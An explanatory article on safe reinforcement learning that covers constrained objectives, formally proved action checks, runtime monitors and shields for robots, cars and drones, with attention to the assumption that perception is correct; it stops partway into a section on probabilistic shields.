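# Safe reinforcement learning under formal action constraints and the assumption of correct perception

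## Learning by trial and error under limits that must hold

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The method became famous through board games, above all the program AlphaGo's success at Go. Researchers have since applied it to driving, manufacturing, trading and healthcare, and in some of these fields a bad trial can injure someone.

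Safe reinforcement learning studies how to keep an agent that learns by trial and error from taking dangerous actions. One branch puts a separate check between the agent and the world that stops any action that could break a stated safety rule. Its designers derive the check by mathematical proof or exhaustive computation, so it holds regardless of what the agent has learned. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) call this approach formally constrained reinforcement learning in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. The proofs usually assume that the check has correct information about the world, such as where the obstacles are and how fast the vehicle is moving. Real agents infer these things from cameras and other sensors, which make errors.

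### Markov decision processes and exploration

Most work in the field models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For a car, the state might hold its position and speed and the positions of everything it could hit. The actions might be braking, coasting and accelerating, and the reward might grow with the distance travelled. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there.

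A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The expectation averages over trajectories, meaning the sequences of states and actions that the policy can produce, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

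The agent typically starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards. It has to learn them by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which is called exploration, and balance this against exploitation, which means using the best actions it has found so far. Exploration is dangerous because an agent that learns only from reward discovers that an action is harmful by taking it, usually many times. Hunt and colleagues write that training can require millions of unsafe actions. In a simulator these actions only use up computing time, but in the physical world they can cause harm. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product on the factory floor, where it could damage itself, the plant or the people working nearby.

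Doing all the learning in simulation, as most people do, addresses safety only during training. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that most applications up to then were simulations that took no account of safety. The finished policy is still a product of statistics, and nothing in the learning procedure rules out unsafe actions in states that were rare or absent in training. Testing is of limited help. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that a purely statistical safety case for self-driving cars would need an unrealistic amount of driving, and that even a slight modification to the system would mean collecting the data again.

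### Penalties, budgets and blocked actions

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) identifies three main ways researchers have tried to make agents safer: changing the reward, adding a second function that measures cost, and blocking unsafe actions at run time.

The simplest approach is to change the reward. The designer subtracts a penalty, so that the agent maximises $R - \lambda C$, where $C$ measures unsafe behaviour and $\lambda$ sets how much reward one unit of it is worth. The result depends heavily on $\lambda$. In a 2017 experiment, Achiam and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a smaller safe region. The robot behaved very unsafely with a penalty coefficient of 1, while with a coefficient of 5 it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. Hunt and colleagues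 note how hard it is to say what the correct exchange rate is between a pedestrian's life and battery efficiency. Even the right coefficient would not be enough to ensure safety. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a hand-written reward can overlook a detail that the agent then exploits, and that a policy trained on a correct reward can still fail in states unlike those it was trained on.

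The second approach keeps safety out of the reward and gives it a budget of its own. A constrained MDP adds a cost function $C$ and a limit $d$, and asks for

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[C_0 + \gamma C_1 + \gamma^2 C_2 + \cdots\right] \le d.$$

Here $C_t$ is the cost at step $t$, which might be 1 whenever the agent is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. This remains the usual way to pose the problem; *SGPC* (November 2026), which presents a new training method, starts from it, for example. Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Each step raises the reward while keeping an approximation of the expected cost within the limit. The algorithm comes with a bound on how far any one step can exceed the limit.

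The budget limits average cost. Suppose each crash has a cost of 1 and the limit, ignoring discounting, is 0.01 per trip. A policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred satisfies this constraint exactly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy the method selects during training respects its cost limit, but adds that the limit applies to expected cost and not to every run. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes that even an optimal solution to the constrained problem can include trajectories that break the safety condition. Limiting an average is appropriate for wear and tear or battery use, but not for collisions with people.

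In theory, setting the limit on expected cost to zero rules out unsafe events. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero implies that the probability of any unsafe event is also zero. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) tried this with ten existing constrained methods on Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks for which a limit of 25 is common. On one of the harder tasks, in which a car-like robot must reach goals among hazards, constrained policy optimisation completed 82% of episodes without a violation, but its average reward was negative, meaning that it largely failed at the task. Their new method earned positive reward there but completed only 66% of episodes safely. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

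There are stricter formulations as well. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven, among them the demand that the cost of the action taken stay below a threshold $\xi$ at every single step with probability 1:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[c(s_h, a_h) \le \xi\right] = 1 \quad \text{for every step } h.$$

So optimisation can express more than limits on averages. But writing a limit into the problem does not enforce it. An agent that meets the limit only through learning can still take the forbidden action if it has not finished learning or has learned badly.

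Blocking at run time removes that freedom. Krasowski and colleagues write the check as a function $\varphi$ of state and action:

$$\varphi(s, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if action } a \text{ is verified safe in state } s, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent proposes an action, which goes ahead if $\varphi$ returns 1 and is replaced by a safe one if it returns 0. Some systems instead offer the agent only safe actions. Both methods limit every action from the first step of training, however poor the policy is.

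The verification behind $\varphi$ must cover more than the next step. A car heading at 100 kilometres an hour for a wall ten metres away has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. An action therefore passes only if every state it might lead to is safe and has at least one passing action. By induction, an agent that starts in a state with a passing action and takes only passing actions always has another available until the episode ends. The function may reject harmless actions, but it must never pass a harmful one. The method applies only where a model covers every behaviour of the system that is relevant to safety. Designers obtain $\varphi$ either by proof, for instance in differential dynamic logic, which describes software and physical motion together, or by exhaustive computation on a finite model, which yields what is known as a shield.

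In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) isolates the effect of filtering actions by running one trained driving policy in four simulated traffic tasks with and without a filter. The filter sets a threshold by spreading what remains of a cost budget over the remaining steps, tightens it in dense or fast-changing traffic, and replaces any action whose cost exceeds it. The average collision rate fell from 0.082 to 0.007 without retraining. Under the accompanying theorem, every executed action stays below the threshold as long as a suitable fallback action exists, but the cost measures closeness to other vehicles, which is only a proxy for collision risk. Tomashevskiy also makes the guarantee conditional on the accuracy of the cost estimate. This kind of filter is weaker than a formally derived one, but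 the accuracy condition applies to both.

### State, observation and state estimate

Fulton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car that must not pass a stop sign. The safety rule uses the car's position $x$, its speed $v$ and the sign's position $m$, and it permits acceleration only while the remaining distance $m - x$ leaves room to brake afterwards. A proof takes these values as given, but a real car has to work out $m$ from a camera image, usually with a neural network.

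The state is the true condition of the agent and its surroundings, here the actual values of $x$, $v$ and $m$. The observation is what the sensors deliver, here the camera image. The state estimate is what the perception component infers from the observation, here the position where the network places the sign. Papers use these terms differently. Hunt and colleagues call the image the state and the extracted positions the observations. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use "observation" only for the output of the perception network and call the image a raw sensor input.

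Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, give the relation between the three a precise form. An observation function $\omega(s, o)$ gives the probability that state $s$ produces observation $o$. A perception function $\rho$ turns each observation into a state estimate, $\hat{s} = \rho(o)$. Perception is perfect if

$$\rho(o) = s \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every } o \text{ with } \omega(s, o) > 0.$$

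The network must recover the true situation from every image that situation could produce. A single misleading image, such as a sign half hidden by a branch, violates this condition if it has any chance of occurring.

The proof concerns $\varphi(s, a)$, the safety rule applied to the true state, but the running system computes $\varphi(\hat{s}, a)$, the same rule applied to the state estimate. The correct-perception assumption is that $\hat{s} = s$ whenever the system checks an action. Under this assumption, the two computations give the same result, so the proof applies to the running system.

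An example with invented numbers shows what happens when the assumption fails. A car at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs $v^2/2b = 20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. Suppose a simplified rule orders full braking once the sign is 40 metres away, and the network places the sign 15 metres too far off. The car starts braking when the estimated distance is 40 metres but the real distance is 25, so it stops 15 metres past the sign, even though the proof is correct and the check worked as designed. If the network had placed the sign 15 metres too near, the car would have stopped early and broken no rule. Safety therefore doesn't require $\hat{s}$ to equal $s$. It is enough that any action that passes the check on the estimate would also pass on the true state. But we can't know that the errors will always be harmless in this way without knowing something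 about them.

The assumption is easy to overlook because reinforcement learning in general makes it too, with milder consequences. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the standard MDP gives the agent direct access to the true state. It adopts this assumption for simplicity and notes that the same algorithms can run on observations instead, possibly with some loss of performance. That is acceptable for a learning algorithm, since the agent only gets somewhat less reward. But once the estimate can differ from the state, a theorem that assumes the true state no longer applies to the system in operation unless someone proves a further result about the difference. Researchers who want such a result often replace the MDP with a partially observable one (POMDP), in which the state is hidden and the agent receives only observations that depend on it.

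Early experiments did not reveal the issue because, as Hunt and colleagues observe, the methods before theirs took noiseless object positions directly from the simulator's internal state. Krasowski and colleagues state the assumption explicitly in a slightly weaker form, that the state is fully observable "with bounded precision", and do not address partially observable problems.

Researchers disagree about how much the assumption of correct perception matters and what to do about it. Könighofer and colleagues grant that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly, but they consider a guarantee relative to a model still worth having. Fulton and colleagues count the assumption among those that fail in real autonomous systems, and on this view it is too unrealistic to support a safety claim. Others, including Hunt and colleagues and Scarbro and colleagues, hold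 that the guarantee itself can include perception error, as a maximum distance between estimated and true positions or as a set of states that probably contains the true one. A fourth view is that the agent should learn the safety limit from its observations. *LS3* (2021) makes an early case for this with a robot-learning method that works from camera images, in which the features that determine whether the robot is safe are not readily available.

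## Proving which actions are safe from equations of motion

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so nobody can check its states one at a time. A proof can cover them all, because the equations of motion describe how each state changes over time. The designer puts the control software and the physics into one model, proves that the model never breaks the safety rule, and uses the proof to identify the conditions under which each action is safe. The work described here uses differential dynamic logic, which Platzer (2019) surveys in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

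### The stop-sign model

The logic describes such systems as hybrid programs. A hybrid program looks like ordinary code, except that some of its steps are differential equations. Fulton and colleagues give one for their stop-sign car, with $x$, $v$ and $m$ again standing for its position, its speed and the position of the sign. Braking slows the car at a rate $b$, and the engine can speed it up at a rate $A$. The software chooses an acceleration $a$ at least once every $T$ seconds, the control interval. The whole safety claim is one formula:

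$$
\begin{aligned}
&v^2 \le 2b(m-x) \wedge v \ge 0 \wedge A \ge 0 \wedge b > 0 \;\rightarrow \\
&\big[\big\{\, \{a := -b \;\cup\; ?\big(2b(m-x) \ge v^2 + (A+b)(AT^2 + 2Tv)\big);\; a := A\}; \\
&\quad\; t := 0; \\
&\quad\; \{x' = v,\; v' = a,\; t' = 1 \;\&\; v \ge 0 \wedge t \le T\} \,\big\}^*\big]\; x \le m
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line lists what must hold at the start. Since the stopping distance is $v^2/2b$, the condition $v^2 \le 2b(m-x)$ means the car still has room to stop before the sign. The arrow means "if all this holds, then".

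The second line is the control software. The symbol $\cup$ means a choice between braking ($a := -b$) and accelerating ($a := A$). The question mark makes the inequality after it a test, and runs that fail the test are discarded. The car can therefore always brake, but it can accelerate only when the inequality holds.

The third line sets a clock to zero. The fourth describes the motion, in which position changes at the rate $v$, speed changes at the rate $a$, and the clock runs. The conditions after $\&$ limit this motion so that the car does not roll backwards and the software chooses again after at most $T$ seconds. The star repeats lines two to four any number of times. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", so the whole formula means that the car never passes the sign. Since the motion may end at any moment up to $T$, the formula also covers every moment between two decisions.

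Safety claims of this kind share the form

$$\textit{init} \rightarrow [\{\textit{ctrl};\, \textit{plant}\}^*]\, \textit{safe},$$

where *ctrl* is the control software and *plant* is the engineers' word for the physical system. The model leaves open which of the permitted actions the car takes. A proof therefore covers every way of choosing among them, including the choices of an agent that has barely begun to learn.

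### The loop invariant and the rule for accelerating

The star allows any number of repetitions, so a proof can't go through them in turn. It relies instead on a loop invariant, a condition $J$ that each repetition preserves. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, set out the three facts to prove:

$$\textit{init} \rightarrow J, \qquad J \rightarrow [\textit{ctrl};\, \textit{plant}]\, J, \qquad J \rightarrow \textit{safe}.$$

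If $J$ holds at the start and each repetition preserves it, then it holds after any number of repetitions, so the proof covers trips of any length. For the stop sign, $J$ can be the starting condition itself, $v^2 \le 2b(m-x)$, which means the car can still stop in time. It holds at the start by assumption. It also implies safety, because $v^2$ is never negative and $b$ is positive, so $m - x$ cannot be negative.

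That leaves the middle fact, which needs a separate argument for each action. After $t$ seconds of braking, the speed is $v - bt$ and the car has moved $vt - bt^2/2$ metres. The left side of $J$ becomes

$$(v - bt)^2 = v^2 - 2bvt + b^2t^2,$$

and the right side becomes

$$2b\left(m - x - vt + \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2\right) = 2b(m-x) - 2bvt + b^2t^2.$$

Both sides have changed by the same amount, so if the car could stop in time before, it still can.

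Accelerating uses up room, so here the proof needs a condition. In the worst case the car accelerates for the full interval $T$. It covers $vT + AT^2/2$ metres, reaches the speed $v + AT$, and then needs $(v+AT)^2/2b$ metres to stop. All of this must fit into the remaining distance:

$$vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2b} \le m - x.$$

Multiplying by $2b$ and collecting terms gives the test in the second line of the program:

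$$2b(m-x) \ge v^2 + (A+b)(AT^2 + 2Tv).$$

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule for a train that must stop before the end of its assigned track section. The paper leaves the rule in its longer form, as the distance travelled while accelerating plus the stopping distance.

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second can brake at $b = 5$ and accelerate at $A = 2$ metres per second squared, with a control interval of half a second. Accelerating for one interval takes it $10 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.5^2/2 = 5.25$ metres and brings it to 11 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes another $11^2/10 = 12.1$ metres, so the car may accelerate if the sign is at least 17.35 metres away. Its stopping distance at its present speed is 10 metres, so it has to brake if the sign is between 10 and 17.35 metres away. With a control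 interval of a tenth of a second, 11.41 metres would be enough to allow acceleration, because the software could switch to braking sooner. The rule contains no safety margin, so a car that accelerates with exactly 17.35 metres left and then brakes stops exactly at the sign.

This proof fits on a page, but proofs about aircraft or several cars do not, and people make mistakes in long proofs. Researchers therefore build them in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic in which a small trusted core checks every step. The prover breaks a program into parts by fixed rules. For example, to prove that a property holds for a choice between two actions, it must prove that the property holds for each action. Where it can solve the equations of motion, it replaces them with their solution, which leaves only arithmetic in the car's case. Platzer reports that the tool was instrumental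 in verifying ground robots, railway systems and the airborne collision avoidance system ACAS X.

The prover also exposes conditions that the designer forgot. Platzer's example is the claim that a bouncing ball starting at height $H$ never rises above $H$. This is false if the ball can be thrown upwards at the start, so the proof succeeds only once the formula includes further conditions, such as a starting speed of zero. The prover cannot find errors in the physics, because it has only the designer's equations to work with.

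### From a proved model to monitors

The proof covers the software in the model, but the car runs different software, perhaps a neural network with thousands of parameters. Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, connects the two by turning the proved model into monitors, which are formulas that the system evaluates while it runs. Each monitor checks whether some run of the model leads from the values before a step to the values after it. Checking this directly is too hard to do on the road because it involves loops, open choices and differential equations. KeYmaera X therefore simplifies the check beforehand, with a proof for each simplification, until only arithmetic on the old and new values is left. Evaluating the resulting formula takes time proportional to its length.

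The controller monitor checks a proposed action before the car carries it out. Writing $a^+$ for the proposed acceleration, the stop-sign model yields

$$a^+ = -b \;\vee\; \big(a^+ = A \,\wedge\, 2b(m-x) \ge v^2 + (A+b)(AT^2+2Tv)\big),$$

together with the requirement that the software leave $x$ and $v$ alone. This is the function $\varphi(s,a)$ for the stop sign. If it rejects the action, the car brakes instead, which the proof has shown to be safe.

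The model monitor checks afterwards whether the world behaved as the equations predict. If $t^+$ is the time since the last decision, the new position and speed must satisfy

$$x^+ = x + vt^+ + \tfrac{1}{2}a^+(t^+)^2, \qquad v^+ = v + a^+t^+, \qquad 0 \le t^+ \le T.$$

After half a second of acceleration, the car in the example should have travelled 5.25 metres and be moving at 11 metres per second. If it is moving at 11.4, perhaps because the road slopes downhill, the monitor returns false and the proof no longer applies. Real measurements never match such equations exactly, so a usable monitor has to allow for a stated amount of error.

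Mitsch and Platzer point out that checking the safety condition directly, though simpler, would be useless because a car that has passed the sign has already broken the rule. Checking the loop invariant also detects the problem too late, when the car can no longer brake in time.

A similar problem affects the model monitor. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, note that a system can discard a bad control decision before it reaches the brakes or the engine, but can detect a departure from the model only through its physical effects. ModelPlex therefore adds a third monitor, the prediction monitor, which checks whether the chosen action would stay safe even if the motion differed from the model by some maximum amount. Someone has to supply that maximum. No monitor can guarantee safety if the real system can depart from the model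 without limit.

### Justified Speculative Control

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, put these monitors around a learning agent and call the method Justified Speculative Control. In their slides, they explain that a proved model establishes "what is safe" but not "what is useful", which the agent has to learn.

At each step, the algorithm evaluates the model monitor on the previous state, the last action and the current state. If the observed change fits the model, the algorithm removes every action that fails the controller monitor, and the agent chooses among the rest using whatever learning method the designer prefers. If the change does not fit, the agent may choose any action. This unrestricted choice is the speculation in the method's name, and Fulton and Platzer consider it justified because a rule derived from wrong equations may forbid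 the action that would prevent an accident. The agent then acts, observes the new state and its reward, and updates what it has learned.

Their main theorem is that if the model is proved safe and the environment is accurately modelled, every state the agent reaches is safe, both during and after training. "Accurately modelled" means that every permitted action, in every state, leads to a change that the equations allow. The theorem gives no guarantee when this condition fails, and the algorithm stops restricting the agent's actions when something unexpected has happened. ModelPlex on its own would switch to the fail-safe action instead.

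Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control, in which a car must follow another without hitting it. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected return of each action in each state. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from each of 12,848 states in which a crash was still avoidable.

| Training method | Crashed | Lost the lead car | Followed steadily |
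|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Justified Speculative Control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

The constrained agent never crashed, in training or afterwards, as the theorem requires. It also followed the lead car properly from more starting states than the ordinary agent did. But in 96% of cases it fell so far behind that it lost the lead car, probably partly because the learning method was crude.

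A second experiment deliberately violated the theorem's condition. With a probability of 5%, the simulator moved the two cars two units closer together, which the model did not include. The constrained policy now crashed from 5 starting states and the ordinary one from 10,561. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent for returning to behaviour that the model describes whenever it had deviated from it. This made little difference when disturbances were rare, but when they occurred half the time, crashes fell from 41 to 34. Fulton and colleagues later wrote that the idea seems to work for small, intermittent errors but is not particularly principled.

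In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a rule is safe for a car driving behind or ahead of another on a motorway. The proof allows the other car to brake or accelerate in any way within physical limits, and the controlled car's braking power to vary within a known range. They then trained a neural network in a public driving simulator, where it performed flawlessly. When the car in front made emergency stops, which had been rare in training, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With Justified Speculative Control around it, the network never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. All the runs started from states in which the proof guarantees that a crash is avoidable.

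The same study shows how easily a simulator can fail to match the model. In the simulator's original configuration, the "brake" action only lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up towards a new target of 15. Prebet and colleagues switched to a configuration with real braking, but the simulator still departed from the equations so often that a full model monitor would have returned false, and so lifted the limits, in most situations. They replaced it with a weaker check that the current state still satisfies the loop invariant. The zero crashes are good evidence for the rule about braking distances, but they don't show that a strict model monitor is practical, because the experiment didn't use one.

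### Learning with several candidate models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) relaxes the demand for a single accurate model by giving the agent several, each with its own proof and monitors. An action is allowed only if it is safe under every model still in the set. After each step, the algorithm deletes the models whose predictions did not match what happened.

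Suppose it is unknown whether the road in the example is dry, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, or wet, with braking at 3. At first the stricter wet-road limit applies, so the car needs $5.25 + 11^2/6 = 25.42$ metres to be allowed to accelerate. If the car then brakes for half a second and its speed falls by 2.5 metres per second, rather than the 1.5 expected on a wet road, the wet-road model is ruled out. At its new speed of 7.5 metres per second, the car needs about 11.2 metres to be allowed to accelerate, compared with about 16 under the wet-road model. An improved version of the algorithm searches the safe actions for informative ones like this. If every state has a safe action that would rule out a given wrong model, the probability that this model remains falls towards zero.

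The designers generate the candidate models before the system runs by changing the equations, the control rule and the proof together. They might add a disturbance to the motion or let a stationary obstacle move in a circle. Fulton and Platzer suggest handling uncertainty about what kind of object a robot is facing in the same way, with one model for each way the object might move.

In a cruise-control experiment with an unknown factor multiplying the acceleration, the method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for Justified Speculative Control, and collected more reward. The theorem behind the method holds only if one of the models is accurate. On ice, the car in the example would rule out both the dry-road and wet-road models, and with no models left, every action would pass the safety check.

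Feng and colleagues replace the list of models with ranges for unknown quantities. Their train responds to a commanded acceleration $u$ with an actual acceleration $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. The check uses the weakest braking that the current ranges allow, and noisy measurements of the acceleration gradually narrow those ranges. Each inference from the measurements could be wrong, so the designer sets a total probability of failure, for example one in a million, and each inference uses up part of it. The agent may choose which measurements to use, but it must do so without looking at their values. Otherwise, it could keep only those that let it go faster. Only the acceleration measurements are treated as noisy, and the check still treats the train's position and speed as exactly known.

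### What the proof takes as given

The stop-sign formula begins with a condition on the initial state. A car that is 8 metres from the sign and travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop, so no choice of actions can stop it in time. The formula is still true, but it does not apply to that car. Fulton and Platzer left such states out of their cruise-control tests for the same reason.

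The proof also assumes that the equations of motion hold. The brakes must always deliver $b$, and the sign must stay where it is. If other vehicles are involved, the model must include everything they might do.

Timing matters just as much. If the software in the example allows acceleration at 17.35 metres but takes a full second to decide again, the car travels 11 metres in that time, reaches 12 metres per second and needs another 14.4 metres to stop, so it passes the sign by about 8 metres. A model monitor can detect faults in the motion or the timing, but only after they have occurred. It can also detect faults in perception, but only if they make successive readings inconsistent with the equations.

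Finally, the proof relies on the correct-perception assumption for the measured values of $x$, $v$ and $m$. This assumption is implicit in the formula, which uses the same $x$ for the value the software reads in its test and for the true value that changes according to the equations and must not exceed $m$ at the end. Fulton and Platzer make the assumption explicit for their learning agent, which they assume "can directly observe the entire state". To drop the assumption, a designer has to give the measured value its own symbol and state how far it may be from the true value, as Mitsch and Platzer do for the water level in a tank.

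## Computing which actions are safe from a finite model

If a system has finitely many states, a computer can examine every one of them, so nobody has to find a loop invariant. This computation usually produces a shield, which removes or replaces unsafe actions. Engineers first built shields for reactive systems, which are programs that respond to a continuing stream of inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents. Computing a shield requires a safety rule and a coarse model of what the environment can do, but not the rewards, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as a delivery drone's destination.

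### From a safety rule to a game

A safety rule can concern sequences of events as well as single states. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or not. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve has to keep its position for at least three seconds to limit wear. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, part of this rule reads

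$$G(\textit{level} < 100) \;\wedge\; G\big((\textit{open} \wedge X\,\textit{closed}) \rightarrow XX\,\textit{closed} \wedge XXX\,\textit{closed}\big),$$

where $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step". A program translates the whole rule into an automaton, a simple machine whose states here record how long ago the valve switched. Combining the automaton with the model of the tank gives a game with 602 states.

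The game has two players. The agent picks an action, and the environment then picks any result the model allows. The agent wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state. Since the environment may pick the worst result every time, the probability of each result doesn't matter.

The computer solves the game backwards. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states and $\text{Post}(s,a)$ the set of states to which action $a$ can lead from state $s$. The computation starts from $U$ and keeps adding states in which every action could go wrong:

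$$D_0 = U, \qquad D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action } a, \text{ some } s' \in \text{Post}(s,a) \text{ lies in } D_i \,\}.$$

With finitely many states, a round must eventually add nothing. The set has then reached a fixed point, and it contains exactly the states from which the environment can force an accident. Könighofer and colleagues call these added states dangerous, and note that the computation takes time proportional to the size of the game. The remaining states form the winning region $W$. In each of them the shield permits the actions

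$$\{\, a : \text{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}.$$

Every state in $W$ has at least one such action, since otherwise the computation would have marked the state as dangerous. An agent that starts in $W$ therefore always has a safe action available.

For the tank, the computation yields a shield with two limits that do not appear in the rule. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which the level could rise by 6 litres, so 93 is the highest starting level that guarantees the tank stays below 100. The shield also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again.

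### A grid with wind

Könighofer and colleagues explain the method with a drone that flies from cell to cell of a map in a southwest wind. This simplified version of their example has a slightly taller building, which occupies cells 5A, 5B and 5C, and the air beyond it is clear. The drone must move north (N) or east (E) at each step, and the wind can turn either move into a diagonal move northeast.

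From 4A, going north leads to 4B or, with wind, to 5B. Going east leads to 5A or 5B. Both actions can end in the building, so 4A is dangerous. So is 4B, from which north can lead to 5C and east leads to 5B or 5C. The second round adds 3A, because both of its actions can end in 4B. The third round adds nothing. From 2A, for instance, the drone can go north and reach 2B or 3B, which are both safe. The shield is then a table of permitted actions:

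| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | N, E | N, E | N, E | N, E | N, E |
| C | N, E | N, E | N, E | N | building |
| B | N, E | N, E | N | none | building |
| A | N, E | N | none | none | building |

In 2A the shield forbids flying east, although the drone could not hit the building until two moves later. It would do so even if wind were very rare. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can be overly conservative when it ignores how likely events are.

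Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of such a shield. It is correct, meaning that whatever the learner does, the rule holds as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. It also interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with events so far, that action could lead to a violation that no later action could rule out. If the environment does something outside the model, the construction counts the game as won, and the guarantee no longer holds.

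The shield assumes correct perception when it looks up the current state in its table. If the drone is in 3B but its state estimate is 2B, the shield uses the entry for 2B, which permits flying east. Unless the wind interferes, flying east from 3B takes the drone to 4B, where no action is sure to avoid the building. Shields for hidden states address this by using a set of possible states instead of a single estimate.

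### Offering a list or overwriting a choice

A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call a preemptive shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. The learning algorithm in effect faces an MDP without the unsafe actions. The agent's experience stays consistent because the action it chooses is always the one executed. Könighofer and colleagues point out that common algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning have masked versions, which accept a list of forbidden actions. A pre-shield can be hard to add to an algorithm that has no masked version.

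A post-shield sits between the agent and the environment and replaces unsafe choices with safe ones. It works with any agent, including one that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. But it complicates learning. Suppose the agent in 3B chooses east, the shield substitutes north, and the drone earns a reward. If the algorithm credits that reward to east alone, it learns nothing about north, the action that earned it. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action the drone carried out.

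Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to train the agent on an unsafe action that the shield replaced. The algorithm can punish the proposed action, which teaches the agent to avoid it without trying it but doesn't guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions. Or it can give the proposed action the same reward as the substitute, but then the agent has no reason to avoid proposing unsafe actions. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. Switching off a pre-shield is also risky, because an agent that has only chosen from lists of safe actions has no experience of how bad the other actions are.

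An agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then picks the first safe one. The algorithm can learn about all the rejected actions in the same step. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid while avoiding another moving agent. Only the version that ranked three actions and received no punishments for rejected ones learned the best route. Versions that proposed a single action or received punishments learned worse routes but were just as safe.

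Shields often speed up learning because the agent spends its time in states from which it can still succeed. In the first of two demonstrations that Könighofer and colleagues published in November 2025, a drone delivers packages while avoiding buildings and a second drone. The shield's model assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds whatever that drone does. The agent with a pre-shield never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, but only after many collisions. Avoiding the other drone was the hard part of this task, and the shield prevented those collisions from the start of training.

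Shields do not always bring this gain. Könighofer and colleagues warn that an agent can learn something useful from unsafe states, and that a restrictive shield can keep it from finding the best policy. In earlier experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, a shield prevented all violations in the Atari submarine game *Seaquest* but didn't change how well the agent played. As in other early experiments, the shield had perfect information. It read the submarine's depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, while the agent learned from images of the screen.

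### Limiting the probability of an accident

Sometimes no action is completely safe, because motors and sensors occasionally fail. A shield that treats every possible failure as certain would keep a drone on the ground. A probabilistic shield uses the transition probabilities of an MDP to calculate each action's risk and permits the action if that risk is small enough.

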